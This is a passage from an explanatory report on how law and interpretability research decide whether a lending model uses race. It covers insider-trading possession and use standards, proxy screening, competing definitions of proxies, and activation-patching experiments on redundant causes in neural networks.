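The Second Circuit expressly left open whether to adopt the possession standard, though Verstein describes that standard as the court's holding. The court upheld the convictions because no reasonable jury could have believed that these traders, whose business was collecting such tips, had ignored them.

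Donna Nagy, a law professor whose work Verstein discusses, defends the possession standard without assuming anything about the mind. Directors owe shareholders candour, so in her view it matters whether the shareholder on the other side of the trade would have acted differently with the information, not whether the director would have. This argument doesn't apply to lending, because applicants already know their own race and address. A lender also can't abstain, since it has to give every applicant an answer.

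### *Adler* and the truck

Another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, required that the trader had used the information in *SEC v. Adler* (1998), a civil case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock market regulator. Harvey Pegram was a founder and director of Comptronix, an electronics manufacturer. On 14 September 1989 he attended a board meeting at which, according to disputed minutes, the chief executive warned that the largest customer would cut or end its orders. Between 19 and 26 September, Pegram sold 20,000 of his roughly 870,000 shares. The company announced the bad news on 6 October, and the price fell from $3.63 to $2.63 over two trading days. The SEC calculated that he had avoided a loss of $17,625.

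Pegram said he was raising money to buy a truck for his son's business. He had discussed the sale with his stockbroker on 1 September, and the company's lawyer had approved a sale in August. His broker had told him that an agreement preventing him from selling would expire on 14 September, the day of the meeting.

The court held that the SEC had to prove use, because the law targets fraud and trading while knowing a secret is not always fraudulent. But it also held that possession raises a "strong inference" of use, which the trader can rebut with evidence that the information had no causal connection to the trade. The judges sent Pegram's case back for a jury to decide, among other things, whether the news had hastened his sale or affected the price he would accept, so a trader who would certainly have sold eventually could still lose.

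The Ninth Circuit took the position most favourable to defendants in *United States v. Smith* (1998), requiring prosecutors to prove that the information made a difference to the trade. Verstein suspects that the rule in *Adler* is much the same, since a later court let a trader overcome the inference just by presenting some evidence of a lawful motive.

### Rule 10b5-1 and the earlier plan

The Eleventh Circuit remarked that the SEC could adopt a possession rule if use proved too difficult to show. The SEC adopted Rule 10b5-1 in 2000. Its current text is *Trading “on the basis of” material nonpublic information in insider trading cases* in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. Under the rule, a trade is "on the basis of" inside information if the trader "was aware of" the information when making it. According to the legal website FindLaw, this reflects the SEC's belief that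 a trader who is aware of such information inevitably uses it.

The rule includes a defence, which the trader has to prove:

- Before learning the information, the trader made a binding contract, gave someone an instruction to trade, or adopted a written plan.
- The arrangement fixed the amount, price and date, or contained a formula or computer program for working them out. Alternatively, it left the trader no later influence over the trade.
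- The trade followed the arrangement, and the trader acted in good faith.

Under the rule, directors and officers must also normally wait at least 90 days after adopting a plan before the first trade, and most other individuals must wait 30 days. Changing the amount, price or timing ends the plan and starts a new one.

When the SEC adopted the rule, it explained that the defence covers situations where the information "was not a factor in the trading decision". An employee could, for example, plan to sell shares a month before each of her son's college tuition bills. So even under this possession rule, a trader has a defence if the information had no effect on the trade and the trader can prove that in one of a few approved ways.

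Those ways all require the lawful reason to have settled the matter first, much as low income does in case 5. But the defence depends on when the information arrived, and the model in case 5 receives income and postcode together. The defence would protect a clerk who refuses applicants for low income before looking up their postcodes, but not a clerk who checks income first after already seeing the postcode. A lender also could not rely on having written its formula before anyone applied. A trading plan is a defence because its formula fixes the trade without the secret, whereas the lender's formula takes the postcode as an input.

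The table applies the standards to lending by analogy. Its last column defines "use" by the but-for test, with everything that carries information about race changed together.

| Case | Knowing possession | Awareness, with the earlier-plan defence | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | used | used | used |
| 2 | used | used | used |
| 3 | used | used | not used |
| 4 | used | used | not used |
| 5 | used | not used, if income settled the refusal before the postcode arrived | not used |

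Rule 10b5-1 did not end the dispute. Verstein found that courts still applied all three approaches, partly because the rule disclaims any other change to the scope of insider trading law. In *Use and Knowing Possession*, Jacobs and Dillon (2023) called it an open question whether the government must prove use.

### What each rule encourages

Verstein objects that both standards give people bad incentives. In an invented example, a trader's own lawful research leads her to buy one share every month. Half the time she gains $12 and half the time she loses $8, so she makes $2 a month on average. If she also learns from an illegal source which way the price will move, she can buy in the good months and cancel in the bad ones, raising her average to $6. She would have made every purchase anyway, so she passes a but-for test, and American law permits nearly all decisions not to trade. The legal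 scholar Jesse Fried had used this kind of strategy to argue against the use standard.

Under the awareness standard she can't buy at all unless she set up a plan in time, so she loses even the $2 that her research had earned. This gives people in her position a reason to avoid learning things. Verstein gives the example of Larry Ellison, Oracle's founder, who has often served on the boards of companies he funds. If what he learns at one company stops him from trading in others, he may contribute to fewer of them. Similarly, a lender under a strict possession rule is safest if it never collects data on race, but without that data it can't easily check its model for discrimination.

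Verstein proposes that two traders who differ only in their knowledge of forbidden information should expect the same profits, which would be $2 a month in the example. His *primary motive test*, which he draws from a wider theory of mixed motives in law, makes a trader liable if and only if the main reason for the trade was unlawful. He argues that the test equalises profits in most cases and comes close in the rest. It is less useful in case 3, where the postcode and the low income each add a point and neither is the main reason.

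### Screening inputs by what they reveal

Lenders follow a version of the possession view when they screen a model's inputs. They reject a feature if it reveals too much about a protected trait, without asking what the model does with it. The screening depends on the feature's *proxy capacity*, Weerts and colleagues' term for how well someone could reconstruct the trait from the feature.

Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, turns this into a test. The tester divides people into regions by the feature's value, for instance ten groups of equal size, or one region per category if the feature has categories. The tester then calculates the protected group's share of each region and flags the feature if the *largest* share reaches a threshold.

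Taking the largest share detects features that reveal the trait for only a few people. In one synthetic data set, Sharma placed most of the group's members in a narrow band of values. The largest share was 0.91, but the feature's correlation with group membership was only 0.02, so a tester who relied on correlation would have approved the feature.

The obvious threshold would be a fixed share such as 95%, but that is much harder for a feature to reach when the group is small. The reason is Bayes' rule:

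odds of membership within the region = B × odds of membership overall

B is the *Bayes factor*, or how many times likelier members of the group are than other people to fall in the region. A share of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the group is half the population, the overall odds are 1, so B must be 19. If the group is 3% of the population, the overall odds are 0.03/0.97, or about 0.031, and B must be about 614. Sharma therefore fixes B and lets the threshold vary with π, the group's share of the population:

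T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

| Group's share of population | B needed to reach 95% | Threshold when B is fixed at 19 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 614 | 37% |
| 50% | 19 | 95% |
| 80% | 4.75 | 98.7% |

The organisation running the test still has to choose the threshold B, and Sharma suggests looking at features reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, which differ between racial groups. This is practical, but it means the threshold partly reflects what lenders already do.

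Lenders also rarely know applicants' race and so estimate it, which makes the results less accurate. Suppose an estimator gives every member of a group a probability of 0.9 and everyone else 0.1. A region whose true share is 95% will then appear to have 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 86%, and could go undetected with a 95% threshold. Sharma corrects for this by lowering the threshold. The correction fails if the estimate relies on the feature being tested, such as when someone tests postcodes against race estimates based partly on where people live.

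### Adjusting a feature instead of removing it

Lenders usually remove a feature that fails such a screen, but Sharma proposes keeping an altered version. A second model, the adjuster, uses the applicant's other features to calculate a correction, which is added to the suspect feature. The adjuster is trained to lower the largest share while keeping the corrections small. Data on group membership is needed only for this training, not for applying the adjuster to new applicants.

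Sharma works for Upstart, a company that runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

On synthetic data, the adjustment reduced proxy capacity by 35% to 72%, and every flagged feature then passed. Where the original feature was highly predictive, the altered version kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that removing the feature would have lost. Sharma also used census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The test flagged education because people without a high-school diploma were unusually likely to have their race recorded as "some other race". In the results below, accuracy means AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random high earner above a random low earner.

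| Version of the education feature | Largest share | Gain in AUC over removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.294 | 0.0102 |
| Adjusted (neural network, medium setting) | 0.161 | 0.0079 |
| With random noise added (medium setting) | 0.256 | 0.0011 |

Education was only narrowly flagged. Sharma set B at 3 for this data, which gave a threshold of 28%, and the cautious estimate of education's share was 29%. With B at 19, as in the synthetic tests, the threshold would have been about 72%, and education would not have been flagged.

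A more serious problem is that the lender's model may be able to undo the adjustment. The adjusted feature equals the original plus a correction calculated from the other features, which the model also receives. If the original value is 10 and the correction is −3, the model receives 7, but a flexible enough model could learn to work out the −3 and recover the 10. Taken together, the inputs contain exactly as much information about race as before, so on a strict possession view, adjusting the feature makes no difference to whether the lender uses race. Random noise does destroy information, which helps explain why it reduces accuracy so much more than adjustment does.

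### Features that pass one at a time

Sharma acknowledges that several features can together reveal the group even when each one falls below the threshold. This can easily happen, as the invented surname and postcode from the start of this report show. The group is 13% of the population, so the threshold is about 74% when B is 19.

| Information | Chance that the person is Black | Bayes factor | Flagged? |
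|---|---|---|---|
| Surname | 40% | 4.5 | no |
| Postcode | 57% | 9 | no |
| Both | 86% | 40 | yes |

A screen that tests one feature at a time can miss two features that reveal the forbidden feature only when the model combines them. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Thirty features have 435 pairs and more than a billion possible combinations, and the larger combinations divide applicants into groups too small for a reliable estimate of the share with the forbidden feature.

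### Information that a model has but does not use

The Second Circuit may have been right about traders, but a model can have information without using it. If a model gives shoe size a weight of zero, the applicant's shoe size has no effect on the decision, even though it is in the file.

The same thing can happen inside neural networks. To find out what information a network holds, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that tries to predict some property from the network's internal activity. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021) found that probes could recover properties of sentences that the network didn't need for its task, even when those properties varied at random in the training data and so could not have helped with it.

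*Amnesic probing* tests whether a network uses a piece of information by removing it. Elazar and colleagues introduced the method in 2021 and applied it to BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They trained a linear probe to detect a property, removed the direction in the network's activity that the probe relied on, and repeated this until a new linear probe did no better than guessing. Then they compared the effect on BERT's predictions with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. Removing information about parts of speech, such as noun and verb, made the predictions much worse. Removing information about where phrases begin and end made hardly any difference, although probes had been able to detect it. Across properties, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much BERT relied on the information.

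This is strong evidence against equating possession with use in a model. But finding no effect doesn't prove that the information was unused. Erasing race from a model and looking for a change amounts to the but-for test with every carrier changed at once, so it would still miss race in case 3.

Erasure can also leave information behind. In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg trained networks to hide Twitter users' age, race or gender from an opposing classifier. That classifier ended up doing no better than chance, yet a new one trained afterwards could still recover the traits. *LEACE* (Belrose and colleagues, 2023) gives a formula that provably stops every linear probe from recovering a property while changing the network's activity as little as possible, but a non-linear probe may still succeed. Erasure can also remove too much. Abhinav Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 that a probe may rely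 on features merely correlated with the property, so erasing what it uses can destroy information the model legitimately needs.

### The cost of removing every carrier

If repayment rates differ between racial groups, no accurate model can fully satisfy the possession view by removing everything that reveals race. Suppose that 40% of applicants from one group would default, compared with 20% of everyone else. A perfect model would refuse exactly those people, so a refusal would be evidence of membership in the first group, with a Bayes factor of 2. To remove that evidence, the lender would have to refuse some people who would repay or lend to some who would not.

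A workable possession rule therefore has to allow some information about race, and the amount it allows affects which reasons remain lawful. Among the 1,000 applicants described earlier, low income is about 2.4 times as common in the suspect postcode as elsewhere. If postcode is closely correlated with race, a strict enough threshold would flag income as well. Case 3 would then become case 1, with two features that carry information about race and no lawful reason for the refusal.

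## What makes an input a stand-in for a protected trait

In the five lending cases, postcode is by stipulation a proxy for race and low income is not. In practice, somebody has to decide which inputs count as proxies for race, and every account of "based on" depends on that decision. Computer scientists, philosophers and courts have proposed several conflicting criteria.

Correlation with a protected trait is not enough to make an input a stand-in for it. Tschantz imagines a model that predicts sickle cell anaemia from a test for the gene variant that causes it. The test result correlates with race, but it would be odd to call it a proxy for race when it is so much more closely related to the disease. Correlation also depends on which population is measured. A feature might correlate strongly with race across the United States, not at all within Georgia, and strongly within Atlanta. If a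 lender sells its model worldwide but most of its customers are in Atlanta, it isn't obvious which population to use.

### Predicting only through the trait

For Prince and Schwarcz (2020), whether an input is a proxy depends on why it is useful. Suppose the law bars a life insurer from using genetic information, and the insurer's model predicts more claims from members of an online support group for a genetic disease. Membership predicts claims because members tend to have the gene for the disease, not because joining the group makes them ill, so it is a proxy for the gene.

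To check whether an input is a stand-in for a protected trait, a tester adds the trait to the model and sees whether the input still predicts anything. Suppose 50% of people with a certain gene make an insurance claim, compared with 10% of everyone else. If 80% of a group's members have the gene, 42% of members will claim. But members and non-members with the same gene status claim equally often, so an insurer that knew who had the gene would learn nothing more from membership.

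Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, gives an example from lending. A bank is not allowed to refuse loans because of marital status, but its model predicts default from changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. Once a statistician adds marital status to the model, both inputs lose all their predictive power.

The criterion excludes inputs that merely correlate with a trait. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a hiring model that scores applicants' vocabulary. If education improves vocabulary and weakens religious belief, the model will disadvantage religious applicants. But vocabulary isn't a proxy for religion here, because it predicts performance through education, not religion.

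The criterion also seems to leave out postcode in lending, the most familiar example of a proxy. Hellman (2025) points out in *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard* that postcode would still predict repayment among people of the same race, because it also reflects wealth and income.

Her objection assumes that a proxy must predict *only* through the trait, which excludes postcode, the standard example. Prince and Schwarcz, whom Tschantz quotes, say the input's usefulness must derive "at least in part" from its link to the trait. Postcode probably qualifies on that reading, but it excludes very little, since income and a great many other inputs may qualify too.

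Redundant inputs also make the test's result ambiguous. Suppose postcode and race always agree in the training data and a lender uses ridge regression, which splits weight between duplicates. Adding race to the model halves the weight on postcode, which makes postcode look like a proxy for race. But if the lender starts with race and adds postcode, the weight on race halves too. Tschantz concludes that the tester needs outside knowledge to tell which input is the proxy.

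### A history of discrimination

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson looks at an input's history instead. According to Hellman's account of Johnson's *The Hard Proxy Problem*, an input is a proxy if discrimination against the protected group set off the events that led it to pick out the people it does. Postcode plausibly qualifies, since discrimination helped determine who lives where.

Johnson doesn't require a proxy to correlate with the protected trait today. Suppose a bank began marking down a neighbourhood because its residents were Black, and still does so now that the neighbourhood's racial mix matches the rest of the city. On Johnson's view, the postcode may still be a proxy, even though it no longer conveys any information about race and so isn't a carrier. A screen for proxy capacity would not flag it.

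Membership in a genetic support group carries genetic information, but Johnson's criterion probably doesn't make it a proxy. People with a serious disease would look for others in the same position even in a society that had never discriminated against them.

### The decision-maker's intention

In American constitutional law, the test is intention. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court considered a state law that gave veterans a lifetime preference for civil service jobs, at a time when nearly 98% of veterans were men. The Court held that this was not sex discrimination unless the legislature had adopted the preference because of its effect on women, not merely despite it.

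Under this criterion, neither the support group nor the postcode is a proxy if a learning algorithm selected it and nobody meant to target the people associated with it. Models would therefore hardly ever contain proxies. The criterion still covers a lender who deliberately picks postcodes to exclude Black applicants, which everyone agrees is discrimination.

*Feeney* requires intention, but Hellman says the law is unclear about whether intention is enough. Suppose a university may not consider race, so it favours applicants whose parents didn't go to college, hoping to admit more Black and Latino students. Lawyers disagree about whether this is allowed.

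On 29 July 2025, US Attorney General Pam Bondi issued Justice Department guidance on unlawful proxies to organisations that receive federal money. According to Cooley's *US DOJ Memo Clarifies DEI Compliance for Federal Funding Recipients* (2025), a law firm's summary, the guidance defines them as the intentional use of neutral-looking criteria that "function as substitutes for explicit consideration of" traits such as race or sex. A criterion chosen because it correlates with race qualifies. The examples include asking applicants to show "cultural competence" or "lived experience", and choosing where to recruit because of who lives there.

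Another law firm, Seyfarth, contrasts this with the government's rejection of disparate impact claims, which also challenge neutral criteria but don't require intent. Under the guidance, a university uses a proxy if it recruits from a postcode in order to reach Black students, but not if its admissions model marks down the same postcode without anyone intending it.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *The AG's July 29, 2025, Guidance on Discrimination*, the guidance gives the Attorney General's view of existing legal requirements and announces no new ones. When Hellman discussed the guidance in October 2025, she still described the underlying question as open.

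### Seven relationships

Tschantz surveyed the definitions in use and broke them down into seven relationships, which the table applies to a lender's use of postcode.

| Relationship | In the lending example |
|---|---|
| Capacity | Postcode can predict race |
| Proxy use | Postcode affects the decision |
| Target unused | The model doesn't use race itself |
| Bottom-line impact | Refusals are associated with race |
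| Consequential use | Using postcode brings about that association |
| Capacity-induced use | The model uses postcode because it predicts race |
| Substitution | The model uses postcode because it can't use race |

Under Datta and colleagues' definition, an input is a stand-in for a protected trait if it can predict the trait and the model uses it. Prince and Schwarcz also require that the model use the input because it predicts the trait. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission normally brings a disparate impact case only if the input can predict the trait, the model uses it, and the overall outcomes differ between groups.

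Some of these relationships are hard to test. To find out whether a model uses postcode because it predicts race, an auditor could train models on many data sets, after breaking the link between postcode and race in half of them, and see whether only the models trained on the intact data use postcode. But there is no standard way to break the link, and the method chosen may affect the result. Redundant inputs can also hide the effect of using postcode, because a model without it may refuse the same people for their surnames.

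Tschantz found no combination of the relationships that was clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination. The case for it is stronger when more of them hold and when they hold more strongly. This helps an auditor decide what to investigate first, but applying a rule against using race requires a yes-or-no answer.

### Hellman's argument

Hellman thinks no single description of a proxy can succeed. People use "proxy" for statistical, historical and intentional connections, so counterexamples can't show that one usage is correct. When readers insist that the support group must be a proxy, she suspects they are instead judging that an insurer that uses membership should be held responsible as if it had used the gene.

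She defines an input as a proxy for a trait if we should treat decisions based on the input as if they were based on the trait. Calling postcode a proxy for race wouldn't by itself make it wrong to use postcode, but the lender would have to justify that use as fully as if it had used race openly.

Whether we should treat one thing as a stand-in for another depends on the practice. If Sarah can't attend a club meeting and signs a form letting Paul vote for her, Paul is her proxy even if they have nothing in common. If the club's president chose Paul instead, Paul would not really be her proxy, even if the rules called him one, because a vote is supposed to be the member's own choice. Correlation doesn't determine whether Paul is her proxy in either case. Hellman argues that we similarly need to know what discrimination is, and why the law protects some traits and not others, to identify proxies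 in discrimination.

She borrows a distinction about what discrimination is from the philosopher Lily Hu. Suppose Jack sincerely rejects race as a reason for hiring anyone, but unconsciously rates Jamal below Jane because Jamal is Black. Jack has discriminated by race if discrimination depends on what caused his decision, but not if it depends on the reasons he thinks he has. On the *reasons* view, only intentional proxies count, so a model will almost never contain one unless someone put it there. On the *causes* view, all three kinds of connection can still make an input a proxy.

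The choice among them depends on why the trait is protected. Hellman's answer, which she illustrates but doesn't defend in this paper, is that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. If a hiring model marks down graduates of Wellesley, a women's college, Wellesley is a proxy for sex, because excluding its graduates expresses much the same thing as excluding women. Postcode is a less clear case, but it is plausibly a proxy for race because people associate lending by postcode with racial exclusion. The university's preference for students whose parents didn't go to college is not a proxy for race, even though the university adopted it to increase racial diversity, because it doesn't express the same thing as a preference based on race.

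Johnson, by contrast, thinks that one description is correct. Hellman replies that Johnson chooses test cases partly by whether they feel "morally dubious", so the choices may reflect the same moral judgement. This seems right, and it explains why the examples never settle the dispute. But it also means that auditors cannot establish that an input is a proxy in Hellman's sense by measuring a model. Her criterion is also hard to apply to a combination of hundreds of inputs, which has no public meaning and so expresses nothing.

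### Inputs that are part of the trait

An employer who refuses to hire wheelchair users might be using a proxy for disability or disability itself. Hellman thinks this makes no practical difference, because we should treat the refusal as disability discrimination either way. With race, however, the distinction between a proxy and the trait itself affects what a tester can mean by changing someone's race.

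American courts once used supposed proxies to decide what race a person was. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the California Law Review, describes the case of Bhagat Singh Thind, whose right to citizenship depended on whether he was white. The question before the Supreme Court described him by caste, ancestry and birthplace. The article argues that many such features helped to make race what it is, so they cannot be cleanly separated from race and treated as colour-blind. It also finds modern courts inconsistent because they have called location and ancestry proxies for race, but not hairstyles closely associated with race.

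In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) uses this idea to argue against the but-for test. Researchers often test for discrimination by sending employers applications that are identical except for a sign of race, such as the applicant's name. The title refers to a 1984 comedy sketch in which Murphy wears white make-up to see how New York treats a white man.

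Kohler-Hausmann objects that experiments with names or make-up reduce race to its signs, though she thinks they get round the familiar objection that nobody can really change a person's race. If race is a social position that slavery, segregation and immigration law created over centuries, it also shapes how people interpret everything else about a person. Two applicants who are the same "except for race" may then differ in ways that matter. She also argues that discrimination is a *thick ethical concept*, one that both describes and evaluates an action, as "cruel" does. Finding that race made a difference therefore can't replace an argument about why the action was wrong.

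Suppose that living in a segregated neighbourhood is part of what it means to be Black in a certain city. A tester who changes a loan applicant's race but keeps the postcode has then changed only part of the applicant's race. Changing the postcode too is better, but the tester then has to decide whether to change income, schooling and everything else that segregation affected.

Experiments on a model are still meaningful, because changing P1 from 1 to 0 and rerunning the model are definite operations. The objection is to describing the result as what would have happened to the same applicant if they had been of another race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) report that most researchers in causal inference define the effect of race as the effect of perceiving it. That definition is hard to apply to a model that receives only postcodes and surnames, because it has no obvious equivalent of perceiving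 someone's race.

### Direct discrimination in Europe

In EU and UK law, the link between an input and a protected trait can determine whether a lender may justify using that input. *Direct discrimination* is treating someone worse because of a protected trait. It doesn't have to be intentional, and the law generally accepts no justification for it. *Indirect discrimination* is applying a neutral rule that disadvantages a group, which is lawful if the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim.

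A decision can be directly discriminatory without mentioning the trait if it uses something "inextricably linked" to it, as pregnancy is to sex. British judges require an exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the trait. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a swimming pool let people in free once they reached the statutory retirement age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, so men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age did not. This was direct discrimination even though other men were unaffected, because everyone the criterion disadvantaged was a man.

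The EU's Court of Justice is less strict. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on large signs alone might be, because some religions require head coverings. That ban would also affect someone wearing a large political badge, so it doesn't correspond exactly to religion. But in *Jyske Finans* (2017), the court refused to treat country of birth as inextricably linked to ethnic origin.

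Weerts and colleagues think the judges in these cases all seem to ask, without spelling it out, whether the person would have met the criterion but for the trait. This test requires a deterministic link, not just a strong correlation. For algorithms, the paper proposes checking first whether an input has this link to the trait, and then whether the model used the input to someone's disadvantage. The second step requires the input to have had a significant influence on the outcome, though it need not be the main cause.

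Simple proxies consist of one input. The Adult census data includes a column for each person's relationship to the head of the household. Its overall association with sex is modest, at 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, because categories such as "unmarried" include both sexes. But 19,715 of the 19,716 husbands are men, and 2,328 of the 2,331 wives are women. These two categories are gendered by definition, so a court would almost certainly accept them as proxies for sex. All 23 people from Laos in the same data are recorded as Asian or Pacific Islander, yet a court would be less likely to accept country as a proxy for race, because the sample is tiny and it is doubtful that these people would have come from another country if their race had been different.

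A *complex proxy* is a combination of several inputs. Suppose a boys' school began admitting girls in a certain year. Neither having attended the school nor being over a certain age reveals a person's sex, but everyone who meets both conditions is male. To look for such combinations, Weerts and colleagues suggest training a second model, of the same type as the lender's, to predict the trait from the lender's inputs. The search can produce false alarms because, among so many combinations, some will match the trait by chance. It is also unclear how complicated a proxy the courts would accept.

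Postcode and surname would probably fail this test in case 1. In the earlier example, the two together gave an 86% chance that a person was Black, so about one in seven people with that postcode and surname was not Black. A European court would more likely treat the refusals as indirect discrimination, which the lender could try to justify.

### When postcode counts as evidence of income

A lender accused of using race might reply that its model uses postcode only because people in some postcodes earn less. If we accept this and treat postcode as a lawful reason, the lending cases no longer involve a forbidden feature.

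| Case | If postcode counts as evidence of race | If postcode counts as evidence of income |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two carriers of race act at once | Same as case 3: the surname and a lawful reason act at once |
| 2 | One carrier of race acts and another is in reserve | Same as case 5: a lawful reason acts and the surname is in reserve |
| 3, 4 and 5 | One carrier of race and one lawful reason | Two lawful reasons |

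If only the surname counts as a carrier of race, the lender no longer counts as using race in cases 1 and 2 on the counterfactual account. Changing every carrier previously reversed the refusal in both cases, but changing the surname alone does not. On the sufficiency and mediation accounts, the lender still counts as using race in case 1, through the surname, but no longer does in case 2, where the surname component was inactive. On a strict possession view, having the surname is enough to count as using race in both cases.

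The lender's reply is weaker if its model also receives each applicant's actual income. Postcode then adds less information about income, and anything else it contributes must reflect something other than income, which might be family wealth or race. But a large weight on postcode wouldn't refute the lender, since ridge regression could have assigned that weight just because postcode duplicates income.

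## What experiments inside neural networks show about each test

The rival accounts also differ in how reliably their tests detect real causes. In the five lending cases, a reader can see the causes in the equations. A language model's equations contain millions or billions of numbers, so researchers instead intervene on its components and observe how the output changes. These experiments show which tests miss redundant causes and why.

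### Swapping values between two runs

The standard technique is *activation patching*. The experimenter runs a model on two inputs, the actual input and a contrasting one that should lead to a different output, and records every component's value in both runs. They then repeat one run with one component's value replaced by its value from the other run. The model recalculates everything after that component as usual.

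*Noising* tests whether a component was necessary by replacing its value in the actual run with its value from the contrasting run. *Denoising* puts the component's value from the actual run into the contrasting run, to test whether the component was sufficient. Let a be the actual input, a′ the contrasting input and M the component. Y(a, M(a′)) is the output on a when M takes the value it has on a′.

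- Noising effect: Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
- Denoising effect: Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)

Noising applies the but-for test to a component instead of an input. The table shows both directions applied to R1, the postcode component in the lending cases. The contrasting applicant has neither proxy, does not have a low income, and gets the loan.

| Case | R1 in the actual run | Decision after noising R1 | Decision after denoising R1 |
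|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | refuse (no change) | refuse (changed from lend) |
| 2 | 1 | refuse (no change) | refuse (changed from lend) |
| 3 | 1 | refuse (no change) | refuse (changed from lend) |
| 4 | 1 | refuse (no change) | refuse (changed from lend) |
| 5 | 0 | refuse (no change) | lend (no change) |

Noising detects no effect in any of the five cases. Denoising gives the same result as the mediation account in all five, because it copies what the component did, and in case 5 the postcode component did nothing. But this match depends on the contrasting applicant. If that applicant also had a low income, the lender in cases 3 to 5 would refuse them anyway, and denoising R1 would change nothing.

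Denoising can also miss causes. The less cautious lender from the first section refuses only if both the postcode and the surname count against the applicant. Denoising either input alone changes nothing, so neither seems to matter, although noising either one reverses the refusal.

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an *interaction*:

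Interaction = Y(a) − Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a, M(a′)) + Y(a′)

The interaction measures how much a component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. Let Y = 1 for a refusal and 0 for a loan. In case 1, R1 has a noising effect of 0 and a denoising effect of 1, so the interaction is −1. For the less cautious lender, either input has a noising effect of 1 and a denoising effect of 0, so the interaction is +1.

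### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-documented redundancy in a language model is in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this ability to 26 of the model's 144 *attention heads*, components that copy information from one position in a text to another. Three of them, the *name movers*, write the correct name to the output. When Wang and colleagues removed these three, other heads wrote the name instead. The researchers listed eight of these heads as *backup name movers*.

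Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the compensation using the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". Removing all three name movers lowered this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and also freezing the backups at their values in the intact model lowered the margin by a further 0.57.

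Also in 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described a broader version, in which later layers of a model compensate after an experimenter removes an earlier one. They called it the *Hydra effect*, after the monster that grew new heads when someone cut one off.

Rescaling explains only a small part of this compensation. Language models rescale the signal between layers to a standard size, so removing one component automatically makes the others' signals larger. When Gong and colleagues held the scaling fixed, the growth in the backups' effect was still about 80% as large.

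A backup that is inactive until another component fails is also hard to find. In case 4, the income component RL is 0 and removing it has no effect, as if it were unconnected to the decision. Gong and colleagues prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can look identical when each is measured alone in the intact model. Their method measures each head's effect before and after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by how much the effect grew. It ranks a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. However, the experimenter must already know which components are primary.

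On the mediation account, overlooking a dormant backup isn't a mistake about what caused a particular answer, since the backup played no part in it. But the backup makes the component that did play a part look less important under noising. One of the three name movers has the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads (2.575) but only the twelfth-largest noising effect (0.294).

Some of the heads called "backup" work alongside the name movers rather than in reserve. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight have practically the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. For a fourth, the noising effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when the name movers are absent. Only a head like this fourth one resembles the reserve component in case 2.

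### Mueller's argument about simultaneous causes

Mueller pointed out in 2024 that experiments on single components are even worse at finding causes that act together than at finding backups. An experimenter who has found one component can remove it and see what replaces it, but if neither of two causes shows an effect on its own, the experimenter has no first component to work from.

In one of Mueller's examples, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both activate a third that predicts country names. In texts with both kinds of terms, removing either of the first two neurons alone may change very little. More varied texts would help reveal their effects, because some would contain only one kind of term.

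Mueller argues that experiments on one component at a time may not miss components at random, so even a few misses in a network with thousands could matter. If a network encodes some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these experiments will systematically miss the more redundant kinds. In a lending model, race is plausibly one of them, since many inputs carry information about it.

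Researchers usually set a minimum effect size and discard anything below it, so they can miss a redundant component that has a small effect. This weakens another possible reply, that effects in a network come in degrees and so even a redundant component should have some effect.

By 2024, as Mueller acknowledged, researchers had demonstrated backups in language models but not yet simultaneous causes.

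### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) derive a general result from the difference between noising and denoising. They describe a network as a set of gates, each with several sending components that feed one receiving component. An AND gate is active only if all its senders are active, and an OR gate is active if at least one is. In an ADDER gate, each sender contributes separately to a total.

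They show that noising one sender at a time can recover complete AND and ADDER gates but not complete OR gates. Denoising can recover complete OR and ADDER gates but not complete AND gates. The proof needs only two senders, A1 and A2, which are both active in the actual run and inactive in the contrasting run:

- In an OR gate, noising A1 leaves A2 active, so the output doesn't change. The same is true of noising A2, so neither seems to matter. Denoising either one turns the gate on, which reveals both.
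- In an AND gate, noising either sender turns the gate off, which reveals both. Denoising A1 does nothing because A2 is still inactive, and denoising A2 fails for the same reason.
- In an ADDER gate, changing either sender changes the total in both directions.

Some search methods delete each unimportant connection as they go. In an OR gate, such a method tests A1, finds no effect and deletes it. Testing A2 then turns the gate off, so the method keeps A2. It finds only one of the two causes, and the order of the search determines which one. An auditor who used this method on case 1 might report that the lender used surnames and never mention postcodes.

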